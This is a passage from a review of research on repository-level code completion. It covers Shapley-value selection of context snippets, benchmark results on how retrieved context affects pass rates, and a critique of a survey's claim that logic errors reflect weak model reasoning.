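Li and colleagues scored each snippet alone, although the model reads them together. Huo, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *RepoShapley*, use a formula from game theory that divides the value of a team's work among its members. Here the team is a set of snippets $S$, and its value $v(S)$ is the average gain per token in the log-probability of the reference. With $K$ snippets, the Shapley value of snippet $i$ is

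$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(K-|S|-1)!}{K!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where $D$ is the set of all snippets. This is the average gain from adding snippet $i$, over all the orders in which someone could add the snippets. With two snippets there are only two orders, so

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\{1\}) - v(\emptyset)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{2\})\big]$$

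In the shop, one snippet could be the line `RATES = RateTable()` and another the class `RateTable` with its method `lookup`. The first links `RATES` to the class, and the second gives the method's name. Suppose the first snippet has a value of 0.1 alone, the second has 0.6 alone, and the pair has 1.5. The Shapley value of the first is ½ × 0.1 + ½ × (1.5 − 0.6) = 0.5, and that of the second is ½ × 0.6 + ½ × (1.5 − 0.1) = 1.0. These Shapley values add up to 1.5, the value of the pair.

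Snippets can also conflict. Suppose the current `rates.py` has a value of 1.4 alone, an old copy has 0.3, and the two together have 0.9:

| Snippet | Gain alone | Gain when added to the other | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| `RATES = RateTable()` | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Class `RateTable` | 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Current `rates.py` | 1.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Old copy of `rates.py` | 0.3 | −0.5 | −0.1 |

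Scored alone, the old copy looks helpful because it contains the name `lookup`, but its Shapley value is negative because it draws the model away from the current version. The third column shows the result of a removal test, which can also mislead. If the prompt holds two identical copies of the definition, removing either one changes nothing, so both look useless. The Shapley formula instead gives each copy half the value.

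Ten snippets form 1,024 possible sets, too many to run for every task. Huo and colleagues therefore estimate the value of a set by adding up the gain from each snippet on its own and putting the sum through an S-shaped curve. This estimate can't detect either of the effects in the table. Because the curve always rises, a snippet that helps on its own always gets a positive value, and the snippets rank in the same order as they do by their single scores. The old copy of `rates.py` would therefore still look helpful.

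Only the next step accounts for interactions. The model completes the code with each of about 18 candidate sets, and the researchers keep the set whose completion is most similar to the reference. With this step, the smallest model trained on the selected sets reproduced 61.3% of the lines in one benchmark. Without it, the model reproduced 38.5%, less than the 52.3% it reproduced with all ten snippets.

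Their other results support the idea that choosing sets of snippets is worthwhile. When they removed the snippets that the trained model had marked for dropping, 54.8% of completions matched the reference. When they kept only those snippets, 34.7% did. They also used the trained model to choose snippets for larger models that they had not trained, which isolates the effect of the context:

| Model | All ten snippets | Selected snippets | Gain in points |
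|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66.5% | 70.4% | 3.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 68.2% | 71.1% | 2.9 |

Unhelpful context still caused both models to get some answers wrong. Newer models have since replaced them, so the size of the effect may differ today.

In one of their examples, the missing code should have registered the end time of an event, but the model, given all ten snippets, wrote a loop that tried several date formats. Huo and colleagues blame the unrelated snippets that their method had dropped. But two of the three snippets it kept deal with date formats, and they seem a more likely source of the loop. Explanations like this need a test, and removing the snippets one at a time would have settled this one.

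### Supplying the right context

If absent context causes most errors, models should succeed when they get the right context. An early test comes from Liang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Replace Programmers for Coding?*, which introduced the benchmark REPOCOD. It has 980 functions from 11 popular Python projects, and about half of them need code from other files. GPT-4o, a leading model of that year, passed the tests for this share of functions:

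| Context | Functions that need other files | All functions |
|---|---|---|
| Signature and description only | 3.8% | 11.3% |
| Current file | 16.3% | 26.8% |
| Search by shared words (BM25) | 18.7% | 27.3% |
| Search by embeddings | 12.9% | 27.0% |
| The functions that the reference calls | 12.2% | 22.8% |
| Search by embeddings, with the reference in the query | 16.3% | 28.6% |

The best result, 28.6%, came from a search that used the answer as part of its query. Supplying the true dependencies gave 22.8%, less than an ordinary search did.

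Neither figure is an upper limit on what good context can achieve. Adding the reference to the query hardly changed the prompt, because on average 22.4 of the 30 functions retrieved were the same as without it. The prompt with the true dependencies, unlike the others, also left out similar functions and kept only the last 1,024 tokens of the current file. Part of its gain over the bare signature must have come from those tokens, because the pass rate rose from 23.6% to 35.1% even on functions that call nothing else in the project. A test that followed the rerun method would have added the dependencies to the best existing prompt.

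Liang and colleagues also found that GPT-4o passed 41.1% of tasks when the word search had retrieved more than half of the functions the task needed, and 20.3% when it had retrieved none. This suggests that retrieving dependencies helps, though functions with few dependencies may also be easier to write.

Later experiments found more benefit from context. In *SpecAgent*, an agent explored the project before the developer asked for a completion, and the context it prepared raised the pass rate of the small model Qwen3-8B by about 10 percentage points over ordinary search methods. That context could include related code, error-handling patterns and drafts of functions that the developer might write next. In *PolyCodeEval* (2026), two coding agents wrote whole projects, either from scratch or from a skeleton of the repository. The skeleton raised the share of fully correct projects by 8.6 percentage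 points for both agents, to 31.0% for Claude Code and 29.3% for Codex, but fewer projects built successfully with it.

Complete context doesn't remove every error. In *RepoReasoner*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) hid the expected value in a project's tests and asked seven models to work it out. Even with exactly the files the test used, the best model, DeepSeek-R1, got 69.1% right. The models date from 2025 or earlier. Predicting a program's output is also a different task from completing code, since a programmer can write `subtotal * (1 + rate)` without calculating a bill. Still, the result shows a weakness in reasoning that better search could not fix.

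### Do logic errors show that models reason badly?

Yang and colleagues found that 52% of the errors in their survey were logic errors, and they conclude that better logical reasoning "should be a priority". This follows only if the labels correctly identify faults of logic, weak reasoning caused those faults, and better reasoning would repair more completions than other improvements that take similar effort.

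The labels are weak evidence for the claim about logic errors. The form offered three kinds of error, so a developer would tick "logic" for most code that resolves but is still wrong, including code that ignores a project function or copies a convention. Similarly, in *Toward Functional and Non-Functional Evaluation of Application-Level Code Generation* (2026), which tested whole programs, most failures occurred after the program could run.

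The survey did not test whether weak reasoning was the cause. Every completion that the developers reviewed had retrieved snippets in its prompt, and nobody reran one with the definitions it needed. The search supplied only four similar functions for each prompt, and the researchers kept each prompt below 2,000 tokens. A similar function may not contain the definition that the new code depends on. The researchers tested definitions in the larger experiment, but never together with similar functions. Missing definitions could therefore have caused many of the logic errors, as in the `round(total, 2)` example.

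The claim about priorities would require the other two claims to be true, along with an estimate of what each improvement would fix and how much effort it would take. A team can usually change its search within weeks, while better reasoning normally means waiting for a new model or training one.

The opposite diagnosis, that missing context is the dominant cause of failure, also lacks evidence. Wang and colleagues make this claim in the CARET paper and cite a benchmark for it. But the benchmark includes only lines that need information from other files, so it can't show how often missing context causes failures in ordinary work.

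Yang and colleagues found a similar share of logic errors in models from three families, Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek, so a quirk of one model can't explain the result. But the shared setup could. A search by similarity uses the unfinished code as its query, so all three models received the same snippets for the same 52 functions, and any snippet missing for one was missing for all. The same developers also rated the output of all three models on the same form.

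The shared search explains the pattern at least as well as weak reasoning does. DeepSeek-V3 has about 21 times as many parameters as the Qwen model, so it should have made fewer logic errors if weak reasoning caused most of them. Logic errors could still have stayed at 52% of its total if its other errors fell at the same rate, and some functions may be hard for every model. The published shares aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

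A rerun could help show whether the logic errors come from missing context or weak reasoning. The team would have the same three models complete the same 52 functions with three kinds of prompt: the original, one with the needed definitions added, and one with unrelated definitions of the same length added. This would produce 468 completions, as many as in the survey, which would take about 47 hours to label at six minutes each. If the needed definitions fixed most of the logic errors and the unrelated ones did not, better context would be the priority. If the errors remained, the case for better reasoning would be much stronger, especially if a stronger model then fixed them.

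### What developers and reruns each contribute

Reruns depend on people to decide which definition the completion needed and whether the new answer is correct. A program can take the needed definitions from the reference and compare the answer with it, but it would count `subtotal + subtotal * rate` as a failed repair, while a developer would recognise it as correct. Developers also notice problems that no test covers, such as working code that colleagues would find hard to maintain.

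Developers can't reliably identify the cause by reading, even if they read the whole prompt. They may suspect that `get_rate` came from the shipping call, but the model might have written that name anyway. Removing the call and running the model 20 times shows how often it still writes `get_rate`. Reruns also show how much the output varies by chance, which a single completion can't, and a computer can do thousands of them overnight.

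If adding only the definition of `lookup` repairs the completion in a rerun, this shows that the definition was enough, but not that a better search would have supplied it. The team has shown the model which of the project's functions to use, while a real search would have to find that definition among hundreds of others. Adding the definition together with several plausible alternatives is a fairer test.

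For some completions, the developer's knowledge is the only evidence of what is correct. For example, a model may round each line of an invoice when no comment, test or similar function in the project shows how to round. A stronger model may round only the total and match the reference, but that would also be a guess. Only someone who knows how the shop bills its customers can say which version is right, so the practical remedy is to write the rule down where the tool can find it.
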